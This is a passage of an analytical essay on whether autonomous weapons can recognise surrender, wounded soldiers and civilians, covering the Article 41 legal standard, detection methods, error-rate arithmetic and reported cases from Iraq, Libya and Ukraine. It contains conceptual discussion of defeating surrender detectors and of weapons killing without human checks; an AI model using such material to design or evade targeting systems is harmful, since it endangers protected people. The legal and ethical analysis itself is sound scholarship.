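Wood replies that the person surrendering has the duty to be clear, so the attacker need not guess at intentions. Additional Protocol I protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. The recognised gestures of surrender also tend to make a person less dangerous, since someone who has laid down a rifle and raised both hands cannot easily shoot. Anyone who waves a white flag while continuing to fire gains no protection. According to Wood, machines can reliably recognise such patterns.

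This is a good reply for ordinary cases. A weapon that held fire whenever it detected a standard gesture would spare most people who surrendered in the standard way, even if its software represented nothing about their minds. Sparrow's own account supports this, because a person who wants their surrender to be unmistakable will usually choose a familiar sign.

The remaining dispute is about who the gesture has to be clear to. A soldier in a trench might raise his hands towards the infantry in front of him, unaware that a drone overhead is also selecting targets. Or he might have a broken arm and be able to raise only the other one. A person nearby would understand either gesture immediately, but software with a fixed list of poses, looking down from above, might not. The words "should be recognized" in Article 41 support the soldier's claim to protection.

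### False surrenders

Soldiers could easily exploit a weapon that holds fire at anyone with raised hands. They could put their hands up when it arrived and go back to their guns when it left. Sparrow points out that this perfidy might go unpunished if the weapon neither records nor transmits its camera feed, because nobody would learn of it.

A weapon programmed to ignore surrender gestures that are probably fake would have to judge why soldiers made them. Sparrow accepts that soldiers may sometimes attack people who appear to be surrendering, if it is reasonable to conclude that they are pretending. Software could easily register that a unit had raised its hands and then opened fire. But if the unit raised its hands again, attacking it would require great confidence that the earlier gesture was a deliberate trick and that the motive was the same this time. One man may have fired in panic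 while the others meant to give up, or the soldiers now in view may not be the ones who fired. In either case, a weapon that treated the whole unit as pretending would kill people who had surrendered.

A firing threshold does not solve the problem of fake surrenders, because the probability that a surrender is fake depends partly on how the weapon behaves. More soldiers will pretend to surrender if the weapon always holds fire, since pretending then carries no risk. But if it never holds fire, soldiers have no reason to surrender, sincerely or not, and will fight to the end.

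An owner could program the weapon to accept every clear gesture of surrender until the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape, which is roughly the test in Article 41 and fits Wood's reading of it. Infantry who walk up to a false surrender may die, but when a drone is sent instead, the main risk is losing the drone, so it can wait and keep filming. The software would not have to judge sincerity, and the owner would accept the military harm from perfidy. That harm might still be serious, because soldiers who have fooled a drone can kill someone else an hour later.

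### Nobody there to take prisoners

An autonomous weapon probably cannot take prisoners, and everyone on the battlefield may know it. Sparrow argues that if no crewed unit is near enough to capture them, soldiers who have surrendered to a machine would be within their rights to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. Surrendering would then protect them from the weapon without taking them out of the war for long. The side using the weapon might come to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous.

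Some military ethicists hold that nobody can surrender unless a unit can accept the surrender and take control of the prisoners. On that view, it is probably impossible to surrender to an autonomous weapon, so the weapon would not need to recognise attempts. Sparrow rejects this excuse, arguing that if the view were correct, it would rule out sending such weapons on long independent missions, because the people they targeted would have no way to give up.

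There is also disagreement over whether helpless people who have not signalled surrender are protected. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol holds that a defenceless enemy is out of the fight whether or not he has laid down his arms. Wood disagrees, because an unarmed soldier who is neither captured nor incapacitated can still kill, and can choose to keep fighting even against overwhelming firepower. On the commentary's view, a man standing in an open field beneath an armed drone is protected if he really has no defence, while Wood would require him to signal surrender first.

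The lack of captors also increases the number of people whom a weapon could wrongly attack, because soldiers who have surrendered wait longer to be collected. The average number waiting in an area equals the number who surrender each hour multiplied by the average wait in hours. If two soldiers surrender every hour and infantry collects them after half an hour, about one will be waiting at any moment. If only drones are present and the wait is ten hours, about twenty will be waiting. An army that replaces infantry with machines therefore needs better surrender recognition than before, unless it also sends people to collect prisoners.

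### How software could detect surrender in video

The most direct technique for detecting surrender is pose estimation. A neural network locates a person's joints in each video frame and connects them into a stick figure. An engineer can then write a rule, for example that both wrists must stay above the shoulders for two seconds, or train another network to classify the figure's movements. The method needs enough pixels to separate an arm from the body. It must also distinguish surrender from climbing out of a trench, lifting a stretcher or waving to a friend.

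Weapon detection would check whether the person is still armed, but "no rifle detected" can mean that there is no rifle or that the software missed one. The software can also mistake a surrendering man's hoe for a rifle, while a grenade in a closed fist is probably too small to detect. It must also track the same person throughout. If he drops his rifle, walks behind a tree and is detected as a new soldier when he comes out, the software no longer links him to the surrender.

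A white flag is easy to see in a clear colour picture, though a machine could mistake white laundry for one. Thermal cameras, which drones use at night, record heat instead of colour. A white cloth at the same temperature as the surrounding air may hardly show up, and the image would not show that it is white.

Engineers would probably combine these checks, and would have to choose how many signs to require. Suppose a surrendering soldier has empty hands, raised arms and a white cloth. Suppose also that each detector finds its sign 90% of the time and falsely reports it for 5% of soldiers who are still fighting, and that the errors are independent. If the weapon holds fire only when it detects all three signs, it will recognise 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of such surrenders. If any one sign is enough, it will recognise 99.9%, but it will also hold fire on about one in seven soldiers who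 are still fighting, and surrender will be easier to fake. A soldier with no white cloth can never satisfy the stricter rule, although the law does not require him to carry one. In practice the errors would not be independent, since smoke can hide all three signs at once.

In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), working at German military institutions, proposed a way to build such a system. They would collect drone footage from the internet and armed forces' archives, with equal shares of day and night scenes. People would label the footage, and a network small enough to run on a drone would learn to distinguish protected people from combatants. When the drone detected a protected person, it would either abort or ask its operator to abort. They also suggested training existing pose-estimation models on the new postures and hardening the network against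 deliberate deception. They roughly estimated that sensors can recognise visual signs from only about 100 metres away.

Hinck and colleagues proposed this but did not build the dataset or train the network, so they have no error rates to report. The detectors that Shuvo, Liezenga and their colleagues tested had no label for surrender, so those tests do not provide error rates for recognising it either.

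### The South Korean sentry guns

Wood writes that engineers have already built surrender recognition into existing weapons. In the supporting endnote, Wood writes more cautiously that certain South Korean systems "are claimed to" have had this ability for a long time. The sources cited are a BBC article and an essay by Alexander Velez-Green, then a research intern at a Washington think tank.

The SGR-A1 is a fixed machine-gun turret that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea. According to Velez-Green's essay *The South Korean Sentry* (2015), the gun can issue spoken warnings and recognise "surrender motions", such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. The essay includes no test results for this. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, states only that the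 gun can "reportedly" recognise arms held high. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a 2007 photograph of the robot during a test with a "surrendering enemy soldier". The photograph is evidence that somebody staged such a test, but not of how often the software recognised the surrender.

These sources disagree on whether the gun can fire by itself. Velez-Green cites reports that it can, under a person's supervision, but also cites the company's denials. PBS's *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger* describes a gun that people operate but can switch to an automatic mode. SIPRI reports that the gun only alerts an operator, who takes over, speaks to the intruder and decides whether to shoot. If SIPRI is right, the operator could recognise a surrender even when the software did not.

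Published accounts also disagree about where the SGR-A1 has been deployed. Velez-Green says it guards the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, with several units reportedly operational. SIPRI says no such gun was ever deployed there, because the 1953 armistice forbids it. It says the South Korean army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq and then retired it. Because the accounts conflict on points this basic, a short statement about what the software can recognise deserves little weight.

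The claim may still be true of sentry guns, which have a much easier job than drones. A sentry gun views people from roughly their own level, over ground its owners know well. It can also call out a warning and then check for a particular response, which is simpler than interpreting whatever a stranger does unprompted. Recognising raised arms under those conditions does not seem very hard. But none of these accounts gives the number of trials, the distances, the weather or the failure rate, and success at a guarded border would not show that a drone could do the same from above a trench.

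The manufacturer DODAAM originally designed another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, to carry out every step of an attack by itself. SIPRI reports that prospective customers worried it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire. According to DODAAM, every customer was using that mode at the time of SIPRI's survey.

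### The wounded and the unconscious

Wood's argument from the word "clearly" does not apply to people who cannot express anything. Article 41 protects incapacitated people without requiring a signal from them, so the attacker has to recognise their condition unaided. Software would need to detect more than blood or a missing leg, because the law still permits attacks on a wounded soldier who keeps fighting.

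Many of the wounded lie still, as healthy soldiers do when they hear a drone. A motionless soldier may be unconscious, dead, asleep, hiding or aiming a rifle. If he is asleep or hiding, he is generally a lawful target. The drone pictures that Hinck and colleagues collected include wounded, dead and hiding soldiers, and the researchers note that a system must distinguish people with protected status from those lying in ambush. Posture may not be enough to tell them apart. A thermal camera can help to identify the dead, whose bodies cool, but wounded and hiding soldiers are both warm. Watching for several minutes might reveal more, but it would use battery power and give a real ambusher time to act.

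Wood argues that the law requires attackers to consider only what they can reasonably be expected to know, and gives the example of a pilot who cannot hear a wounded man's screams. Wood also expects autonomous weapons to recognise incapacity better as their sensors improve. The pilot comparison is less helpful for a small drone that hovers twenty metres above a man for a minute, because its camera may record his wounds in more detail than any pilot could see. If the drone's owner could have had someone watch that video, it is hard to argue that the information was not reasonably available.

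Hinck and colleagues suggest that software should identify people who are actively fighting and exclude everyone else from attack, which would avoid the need to diagnose who is out of action. That rule would protect an unconscious soldier, because he is doing nothing hostile. It would also protect every soldier who was merely hiding, and armies would have to decide whether they could accept that.

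### How reliable is reliable enough

People also miss surrenders, so anyone who demands that machines never miss one has to explain why. Sparrow describes three standards a weapon might have to meet.

The least demanding standard is the actual performance of human soldiers. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has defended this standard for telling combatants from civilians. It suits anyone who judges the rules of war by their consequences, because a machine that made fewer wrongful attacks than the soldiers it replaced would save lives. Applying it requires knowing how often soldiers shoot people who are surrendering, which armies have little incentive to record. A machine might also be better than soldiers on average but much worse in particular circumstances, such as at night.

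Sparrow calls the next level the reasonable expectation standard. Because soldiers in the field are sometimes negligent or do not bother to check, this standard compares the machine with soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered. The argument for it is that an army owes a surrendering person no less when it sends a robot than when it sends a human. People who see protection from attack as a right, rather than as a means of reducing total harm, should insist on at least this standard.

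The most demanding standard is near perfection. A soldier who does his best and makes a mistake may deserve no blame, but the person he shot still had a right not to be attacked. Nobody asks more of soldiers because human senses and attention are limited, but Sparrow sees no obvious upper limit of that kind for machines. Sparrow calls this case arguable and does not choose among the three standards. Near perfection would be hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon misses fewer than one surrender in 1,000, its makers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a miss.

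The reasonable expectation standard seems the most defensible in both law and ethics, since it matches the phrase "should be recognized". It also leaves the most room for argument, because people will disagree about what a conscientious soldier would have noticed from a drone's position.

### Tight leash and long leash

How much this difficulty matters depends on how long the weapon operates alone and who has looked at the target. Sparrow uses a torpedo to illustrate a weapon on a "tight leash". A submarine's crew observes an enemy warship, sees no sign of surrender and fires. A modern heavyweight torpedo can run for up to about forty minutes at maximum range, and the ship might surrender before it hits. Sinking the ship would then be a tragedy but not a war crime. The torpedo does not need to recognise surrender because the person who fired it was responsible for checking and did so.

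An underwater vehicle on a "long leash" patrols a wide area with orders to attack all military shipping it finds there. The person who launches it may not know which ships it will meet or whether they will have surrendered by then. The vehicle is more likely than the torpedo to meet a ship that has surrendered, but the chance does not keep growing in proportion to time, because captured crews eventually leave the area.

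Sparrow's distinction combines the time between launch and impact with the weapon's freedom to choose its target, but the two can vary independently. A drone sent for five minutes into a trench that nobody has observed has little time to act, but nobody has checked its target. The torpedo takes forty minutes to arrive, though the crew that fired it at least looked at the ship first. Whether someone has checked the particular target seems to matter more than how long the weapon takes to reach it.

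Launching an autonomous vehicle can be defended on the grounds that the person who launches it accepts responsibility for the risk, and that the launch is permissible if the risk is low enough. One of Sparrow's two objections is that the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person whose life is at stake, in which case a good average result does not fulfil it. Suppose a weapon on land encounters 2,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 100 are surrendering. It recognises 90% of the surrenders and wrongly spares 5% of the other soldiers, so it attacks 1,805 who are still fighting and 10 who have surrendered. More than 99% of its attacks are on lawful targets, which its commander might find acceptable. Each surrendering soldier nevertheless had a one in ten chance of being attacked without any human checking whether he had surrendered.

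The other objection is that such a launch may amount to denying quarter, the traditional term for refusing to spare those who surrender. The commander may not want anyone to die while surrendering, and may wish the software were better. That may be a sufficient answer if the ban on denying quarter only forbids armies to deny the chance to surrender on purpose, but not if it also requires them to protect that chance.

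Wood's claim that the launch is the attack makes it harder to defend giving a weapon wide freedom after launch. Sparrow reasons that, on this view, the user is most naturally seen as attacking everything the weapon might strike. The more enemy units fit the target profile, the more likely it is that one of them has surrendered, and the user is then implicated in attacking it. Treating the machine as the attacker would avoid this problem, but would leave it unclear who is responsible for the death. Wood rules out that option, and would presumably say that the law judges commanders on what they could know at launch.

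Sparrow looked to mines for a precedent and found a mixed one. States have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, and a 1907 convention forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour. But anti-tank mines and moored naval mines remain lawful, although they cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow ended up "conflicted". A low enough risk might make it acceptable to leave a weapon unsupervised for long periods, but it still seemed wrong to launch one that could strike a target months later even if the target had surrendered.

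Wood is closer to Sparrow on this point than the rest of the article suggests. In a note, Wood accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would breach the ban on fighting with the aim of leaving no survivors. Every autonomous weapon will therefore arguably need at least minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, or limits that achieve the same result, such as being able to strike only once, so that it cannot go on to kill the people it has wounded. A one-way attack drone meets that condition because it destroys itself when it strikes, as long as its owner does not send another to attack the survivors.

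## Surrenders to drones and ground robots in Ukraine and earlier wars

Soldiers have surrendered to drones and ground robots many times. In almost all of these cases, a person was watching through the machine's camera and deciding what to do, although press reports often credit the machine with taking the prisoners. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about software than they first seem.

### Faylaka Island, 1991

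In the 1991 Gulf War, American battleships used the Pioneer, a small propeller-driven drone with a camera, to see where their shells were landing. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* (2020), the USS Missouri had just shelled Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, when the USS Wisconsin sent its Pioneer over at low altitude. The defenders heard the engine, expected more shells, and waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets. The drone's crew called the Wisconsin's captain, told him the Iraqis wanted to surrender, and asked what to do with them.

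The details are uncertain. An older U.S. Navy history credits the Missouri's drone instead and describes hundreds of soldiers waving white flags. A picture caption, Album's *Pioneer RQ-2A UAV*, mentions only "several" soldiers, whom American ground troops captured later. William Arkin writes in *Drone of the Day* that his book on drones, *Unmanned*, "completely debunked" the anecdote. Some Iraqis may well have waved at a Pioneer, since the fact sheet says every unit flying one had people try to signal to it. But in the fact sheet's version, the drone only sent back pictures, and its crew worked out what the bedsheets meant.

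### The Apache case of 2007

On 22 February 2007, an American Apache helicopter, call sign Crazyhorse 18, attacked insurgents near Baghdad after a mortar attack. The unit's log, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, records that the men drove off in a dump truck, came under fire and got out "wanting to surrender". The fuller text printed by Common Dreams (2010) records that they then got back into the truck and headed north. The crew was cleared to attack, and according to the log, a lawyer had said the men "can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets". The crew missed with a missile, then followed two men to a shack and killed them there. Channel 4 News, which had early access to the logs, could not independently verify them.

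Other lawyers rejected the advice. Claude Bruderlein, a Harvard specialist in humanitarian policy, called it "ridiculous" in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011), arguing that protection does not depend on whether the attacker can take prisoners. An American military handbook from 2005 also said that people could surrender by any means that communicated the intent to give up. The best defence of the attack is probably that the men drove away, because someone who tries to escape loses protection under Article 41. But the reason recorded in the log is the lawyer's rule about aircraft.

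Other helicopter crews managed to accept surrenders. About six weeks earlier, one crew had fired rockets at a truck, and two men got out and surrendered to the helicopter. Ground troops then detained them. Another crew kept a surrendering man in view until troops arrived. We Are The Mighty, a military news and culture site, says the battalion involved in the 2007 case had held fire on surrendering Iraqi tank crews in 1991.

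The Apache crew recognised that the men wanted to surrender and said so over the radio. The men died because of the rule the Americans applied. A weapon that recognised surrender perfectly would also have attacked them if its programmers had followed the same legal advice.

Military records may also omit surrenders. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism compared another log, from July 2004, with leaked footage of the same attack. The footage shows an Apache killing a man who has left his car with his hands behind his head. The log lists a dead fighter and several weapons but does not include the position of his hands. Channel 4 News cautions that nobody knows for certain whether he was surrendering. Still, a researcher estimating from the logs how often helicopter crews miss surrenders would not have counted this as a possible case.

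### How surrender to a drone works in Ukraine

Ukraine has turned surrendering to a drone into a procedure. It began with a single unplanned case in 2022, according to the Deccan Herald, which persuaded the military that it could repeat the idea. That December the General Staff published a video in Russian with instructions, as reported by Balachuk (2022), in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*. The steps are as follows:

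1. The Russian soldier contacts I Want to Live, a Ukrainian government project, by telephone or online. He tells a handler that he wants to give up, and the handler gives him instructions and the coordinates of a meeting point.
2. He goes there at the agreed time and waits for a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors.
3. When it arrives, he faces it and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has been understood.
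4. The drone flies towards Ukrainian positions at walking speed and he follows it. If its battery runs out, he waits for a replacement.
5. Ukrainian soldiers meet him and take him prisoner.

The Ukrainians therefore know the soldier's intention before any drone takes off. *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender*, a post on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, points out that he first expresses it to a human handler. His raised hands mainly confirm that he is the person the operator expects at the meeting point.

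I Want to Live's *About the project* tells soldiers who cannot call ahead to throw away their weapon, raise their hands, hold a white cloth if they have one, walk towards the nearest Ukrainian position and shout that they are surrendering. Ukrainian units also invite surrenders directly. In February 2025 an airborne brigade fitted a drone with a loudspeaker and, after a several-day operation, captured nine Russians near Pokrovsk, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Nine Russians surrender to drone with loudspeaker operated by Ukrainian paratroopers* (2025).

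Lawyers disagree about when such a surrender takes effect. On the strict view, surrender requires a captor on the spot, so the soldier is not protected until he reaches Ukrainian troops. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones*, a 2023 Articles of War piece by two American military law teachers, rejects this view. It compares the operator to a lone infantryman sent to fetch a group of prisoners. It argues that the soldier is under Ukrainian control once he has raised his hands and begun to follow the drone's lead, even if the drone is unarmed.

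They also raise a practical problem that matters more as weapons become autonomous. The walk may take a long time, and the operator's unit has to tell other Ukrainian forces that the man following the drone is now protected. A radio message is enough if people control the other weapons. An autonomous drone targeting soldiers in the same area would have to receive the message or recognise that the man had already surrendered. By then he may have lowered his arms, because few people can walk a kilometre or two with their hands up.

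### The Kharkiv assault and the January 2026 footage

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a Russian position in the Kharkiv region and captured its defenders using only drones and ground robots. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) reported the statement. The trade site DroneXL describes the attack. A first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by live video, hit the entrance to a dugout. A ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines then drove up and exploded. When a second robot approached, the survivors held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and a quadcopter led them to Ukrainian lines.

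One of the Ukrainian soldiers says in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* that his team had orders to hit the dugout again, and that the Russians "very quickly put the sign out". In the Philadelphia Inquirer's (2025) version of what seems to be the same assault, a robot fired a rocket and broadcast "Surrender or die", and seventeen Russians came out with their hands up. The accounts conflict on what the robots did, but none mentions software recognising the surrender. The soldier's account suggests his team saw the sign and called off the second explosion.

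The operators understood the cardboard sign at once, although a sign is not a usual gesture of surrender. A detector that checked only for raised arms would have missed it. Software that reads text in images could have recognised it, if someone had installed that software and linked it to a rule for holding fire.

The robot in the January 2026 footage had some AI. Its manufacturer, DevDroid, released a video in which three Russian soldiers approach an armed ground robot one at a time, take off their gear and lie down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) called the robot "an autonomous combat machine". But Litnarovych, reporting for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, described it as remotely operated, and the outlet later reported, citing DevDroid, that it guided the prisoners under remote control.

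Both descriptions may have some basis. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault* says that this type of robot can automatically detect, acquire and track targets for its machine gun. Such software could have tracked the three men on the operator's screen just as it would track attackers. If the reports of remote control are right, the operator made the decision not to fire.

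### Operation Vivaldi, autumn 2026

Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in September 2026 during Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive in the Donetsk region. Its Third Army Corps used heavy drones to drop ground robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* (2026) describes a planning team and on-duty operators running these missions. Kottasová and Vlasova's *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (CNN, 2026) also reports that people controlled the robots from command centres in Ukrainian-held territory.

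The robots helped break up the Russian defences, but the prisoners do not seem to have surrendered to them. The corps's video shows dozens of men walking through a forest in single file, watched by Ukrainian guards. CNN could not verify the video or the Ukrainian claims. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), the corps's chief of staff, Petro Horbatenko, said that the men were encircled and starving, and that whole units came out in an organised way with their officers. If that is accurate, this was a fairly traditional mass surrender that the Ukrainians had little difficulty recognising.

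### What the operators contributed

The operators in these cases did more than identify gestures. They answered people who signalled, led them to safety and, in Kharkiv, abandoned an attack already under way. Engineers could probably automate much of the arranged procedure, since a drone can easily fly to a set of coordinates, check for raised hands, bob up and down and lead the way at walking speed.

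But success at a meeting point would be little evidence that a detector would work on a weapon searching for targets, where a much smaller share of the soldiers would be surrendering. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of surrendering soldiers and wrongly reports a surrender for 5% of the others. If 95 of every 100 soldiers at the meeting point are surrendering, more than 99% of its reports will be right. On a stretch of front where 10 of 1,000 soldiers are surrendering, it will report 9 real surrenders and about 50 false ones. A weapon that held fire after every report would spare about 50 soldiers who were still fighting, and its owner would be tempted to switch the detector off.

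The reported cases also cannot show how often human operators recognise surrender. *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* (Khomenko, 2026) cites Ukraine's defence minister as saying that more than 100 Russians surrendered to drone units in the winter of 2026. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many others tried to surrender and died. Most of the published footage comes from the units that took the prisoners or from companies that sell the robots, and neither has much reason to publish failures.

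A UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported in 2025 that both sides had used drones to kill or injure visibly wounded soldiers who could no longer defend themselves. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet from the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, lists attacks on wounded and surrendering people among the typical violations involving unmanned systems, though the list does not show how common they are.

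Russian forces have also reportedly attacked their own men for surrendering. UNITED24 Media's *A Real Hero Is a Dead Hero* relays a claim by I Want to Live that a Russian drone struck a Russian soldier near Chasiv Yar as he tried to surrender. Horbatenko made a similar accusation about Operation Vivaldi. These claims come from one side of the war, and I Want to Live exists to encourage Russians to surrender.

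If the Chasiv Yar claim is true, the pilot probably understood the soldier's gesture and attacked because of it. Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly argue that software is better than a vengeful pilot in this respect, because it has no anger and does not punish deserters unless somebody programs it to. But this does not help a surrendering soldier if the weapon attacks everyone in the area.

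### The "Terminator mode" test

In an interview published by *New Scientist* on 10 June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described a test from about two years earlier. He said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters on a pre-programmed route to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked whatever they found.

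Nobody could watch the autonomous drones attack, because there was no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all". People later flew other drones over the area, found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers.

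Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the story comes from one person in the defence industry and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine's official policy does not allow drones to attack people without human involvement. Reports differ on whose drones they were. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* attributes them to Kokhanovskyy's company, while *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) says the test did not involve Aero Center.

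The test plausibly took place. Kokhanovskyy has little obvious reason to invent a test that Ukrainian policy would seem to forbid, although a drone maker may gain from a reputation for advanced technology. The evidence that the drones killed the two soldiers is weaker, since artillery and piloted drones were also killing people around Chasiv Yar in 2024. Even if the drones did kill them, that accounts for three targets at most, and nobody has said what happened to the rest of the ten drones.

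The test provides almost no evidence about whether the drones could recognise surrender. A body on the ground does not show whether the soldier had raised his hands or was already too badly wounded to fight. Kokhanovskyy's statement that "everything it sees will be killed" suggests that the drones had no rule for sparing anyone, but it could be a simplified sales description of a more complicated program. If it is literally true, the test may have breached the ban on fighting to leave no survivors. Even if each drone could strike only once, another of the ten could have attacked anyone the first had wounded.

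### Libya, 2020

The Ukrainian test may not have been the first attack of its kind. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that Libyan government forces had hunted down retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, in 2020. The panel said the government forces had used remotely piloted drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

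The panel's wording does not support the many news reports that presented this as the first time a machine had chosen to kill a person. The panel named several kinds of weapon together, did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, and did not establish that any particular drone was operating autonomously when it attacked. The manufacturer later said that the Kargu-2 needs an operator's command to attack. As with the Ukrainian test, no public video shows an autonomous drone selecting a person.

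Even if a Kargu-2 did attack Haftar's troops by itself, it did not necessarily ignore a surrender, because retreating does not clearly signal surrender. Retreating soldiers may regroup and fight the next day, and the law generally allows the enemy to attack them. The panel did not report whether any of the men fleeing in Libya had raised their hands or were too badly wounded to fight.

Surrender-recognition software that treated running away as a sign of giving up would spare many soldiers who were still lawful targets. It could also mistake a soldier following I Want to Live's instructions for an attacker, because he would be walking towards the Ukrainian lines.

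## Telling civilians from combatants by appearance and behaviour

A soldier who wants to surrender has to show it, but the law protects civilians without requiring them to do anything. A farmer carrying a hoe may not even know that a drone is overhead. Software that is supposed to spare him can go only by his clothes, the object on his shoulder, where he is and how he moves.

### What each cue proves

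A uniform is the best single cue. In a war between regular armies, a person in enemy combat dress is almost certainly a member of the enemy's forces. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* holds that machines can already match clothing to a uniform. But military medics and chaplains also wear uniforms, and the law protects them. Ordinary clothes are weaker evidence that someone is a civilian, because some fighters have no uniforms and others avoid wearing them.

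A rifle shows that a person can fight, but not whether he is fighting or for which side. In civil wars and failed states, civilians may need to carry the same weapons as the fighters around them. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller cite a commercial security system that identifies weapons on people walking through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. A drone rarely gets such a close view, and even perfect weapon detection would not show which side the carrier is on. Fighters can also hide their weapons. Irregular fighters who cannot otherwise distinguish themselves from civilians must carry arms openly during an engagement, but Wood notes that "openly" does not necessarily mean "easily visible".

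No civilian vehicle looks like a tank, but some anti-tank weapons search by sound or ground vibration and can confuse tanks with construction machinery. Military and civilian trucks are harder to tell apart. Trabucco and Heller give the example of a civilian truck full of building supplies, parked where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, a soldier or a machine has to recognise that it is a vehicle, then that it is a truck, then that it is a civilian truck, and finally that its load is not ammunition. The first three steps are ordinary object recognition, but the last may be impossible if a tarpaulin covers the load.

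Movement is ambiguous in much the same way. Someone digging may be making a trench, a drain or a grave. Aid workers travel in organised convoys, often in armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and keep in regular contact with armed groups so that nobody attacks them by mistake. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* points out that these safety measures make aid workers resemble a military unit to pattern-matching software.

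Location is weak evidence that a person is a combatant. Some civilians stay near the front because they are old, poor or unwilling to leave, and an army can put its command post in their apartment block. Location also makes other cues look stronger than they are. A farmer whose land is near the front line may show three suspicious signs just by working there: he is close to the fighting, carries a long object and walks along the edge of a field. Software that counted these signs as independent evidence would be far too confident that he was a combatant.

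### Wars with and without uniforms

Wood sees the most room for autonomous weapons in wars between regular armies. These armies spend much of their effort destroying equipment, and for a weapon that attacks only tanks or jets, distinguishing military from civilian mostly means recognising the object. Where fighters dress like everyone else, Wood accepts that it is practically impossible for either people or machines to tell them from civilians while nobody is fighting.

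The legal categories do not match this contrast exactly. Civilians fought on a large scale in parts of the Second World War, a war between states, while some Central American guerrilla wars involved groups that were easy to recognise. The war in Ukraine began between two uniformed armies, but the cues have become less reliable as it has gone on.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), by a reporter who accompanied Ukrainian drone units, reports that a Ukrainian pilot predicted in 2023 that Russian soldiers would start using civilian vehicles to escape drones. Images of assaults in civilian vehicles later appeared in Ukrainian media. Another pilot said that Russians had attacked his unit's positions in Ukrainian uniforms. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, wrote that Russian forces in cities often use scouts in civilian clothes, some of them unarmed. Most of this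 testimony comes from one side, and nobody gives a count of such cases. But Wood writes that both armies have used civilian vehicles for supplies, evacuating the wounded and assaults, because they are short of military ones.

Suppose that 99% of civilian journeys near the front are in civilian cars, but only 1% of military journeys are. A civilian journey is then 99 times as likely as a military one to be in a civilian car, so a civilian car is strong evidence that the people inside are civilians. If the army starts making half its journeys in civilian cars, the ratio falls to about two. Civilians' cars then no longer do much to protect them from being mistaken for combatants, even though civilians have not changed their behaviour.

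AI Frontiers reports that Ukraine changed its drone training so that pilots treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. One Ukrainian soldier praised automated guidance but said he had seen it lock on to a target whether or not it was a civilian vehicle. He may have been describing software that follows whatever object a person selects. If so, the software was not designed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, and locking on to a civilian vehicle was not a recognition error.

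### A man on a roof with a telephone

Three men stand on separate roofs, looking towards the same road and talking on mobile phones. One is warning fighters that a patrol is coming, another is correcting a mortar crew's aim, and the third is telling his sister not to drive home that way. The first two are probably taking a direct part in hostilities and may be lawful targets while they do so, but the third is a civilian whom nobody may attack.

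A lookout reporting troop movements by phone from a roof and a civilian making an ordinary call there differ in what they are saying and to whom, which a camera cannot show at any resolution. Direct participation in hostilities depends on how an act relates to the harm it is likely to cause and the side it is meant to help. That relation is not visible in the person's image, so an engineer has no feature to label. A network trained on thousands of pictures labelled "lookout" would learn to recognise people on roofs with phones, whether or not they were taking part in the fighting.

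Watching a man on the phone for longer helps only a little in telling whether he is directing mortar fire at a patrol. A mortar observer will tend to speak just after each explosion, and the next shell will land closer to the patrol. But a frightened man describing the explosions to his sister will also speak just after each one. Intercepting the calls could show which he is, although interception introduces its own errors.

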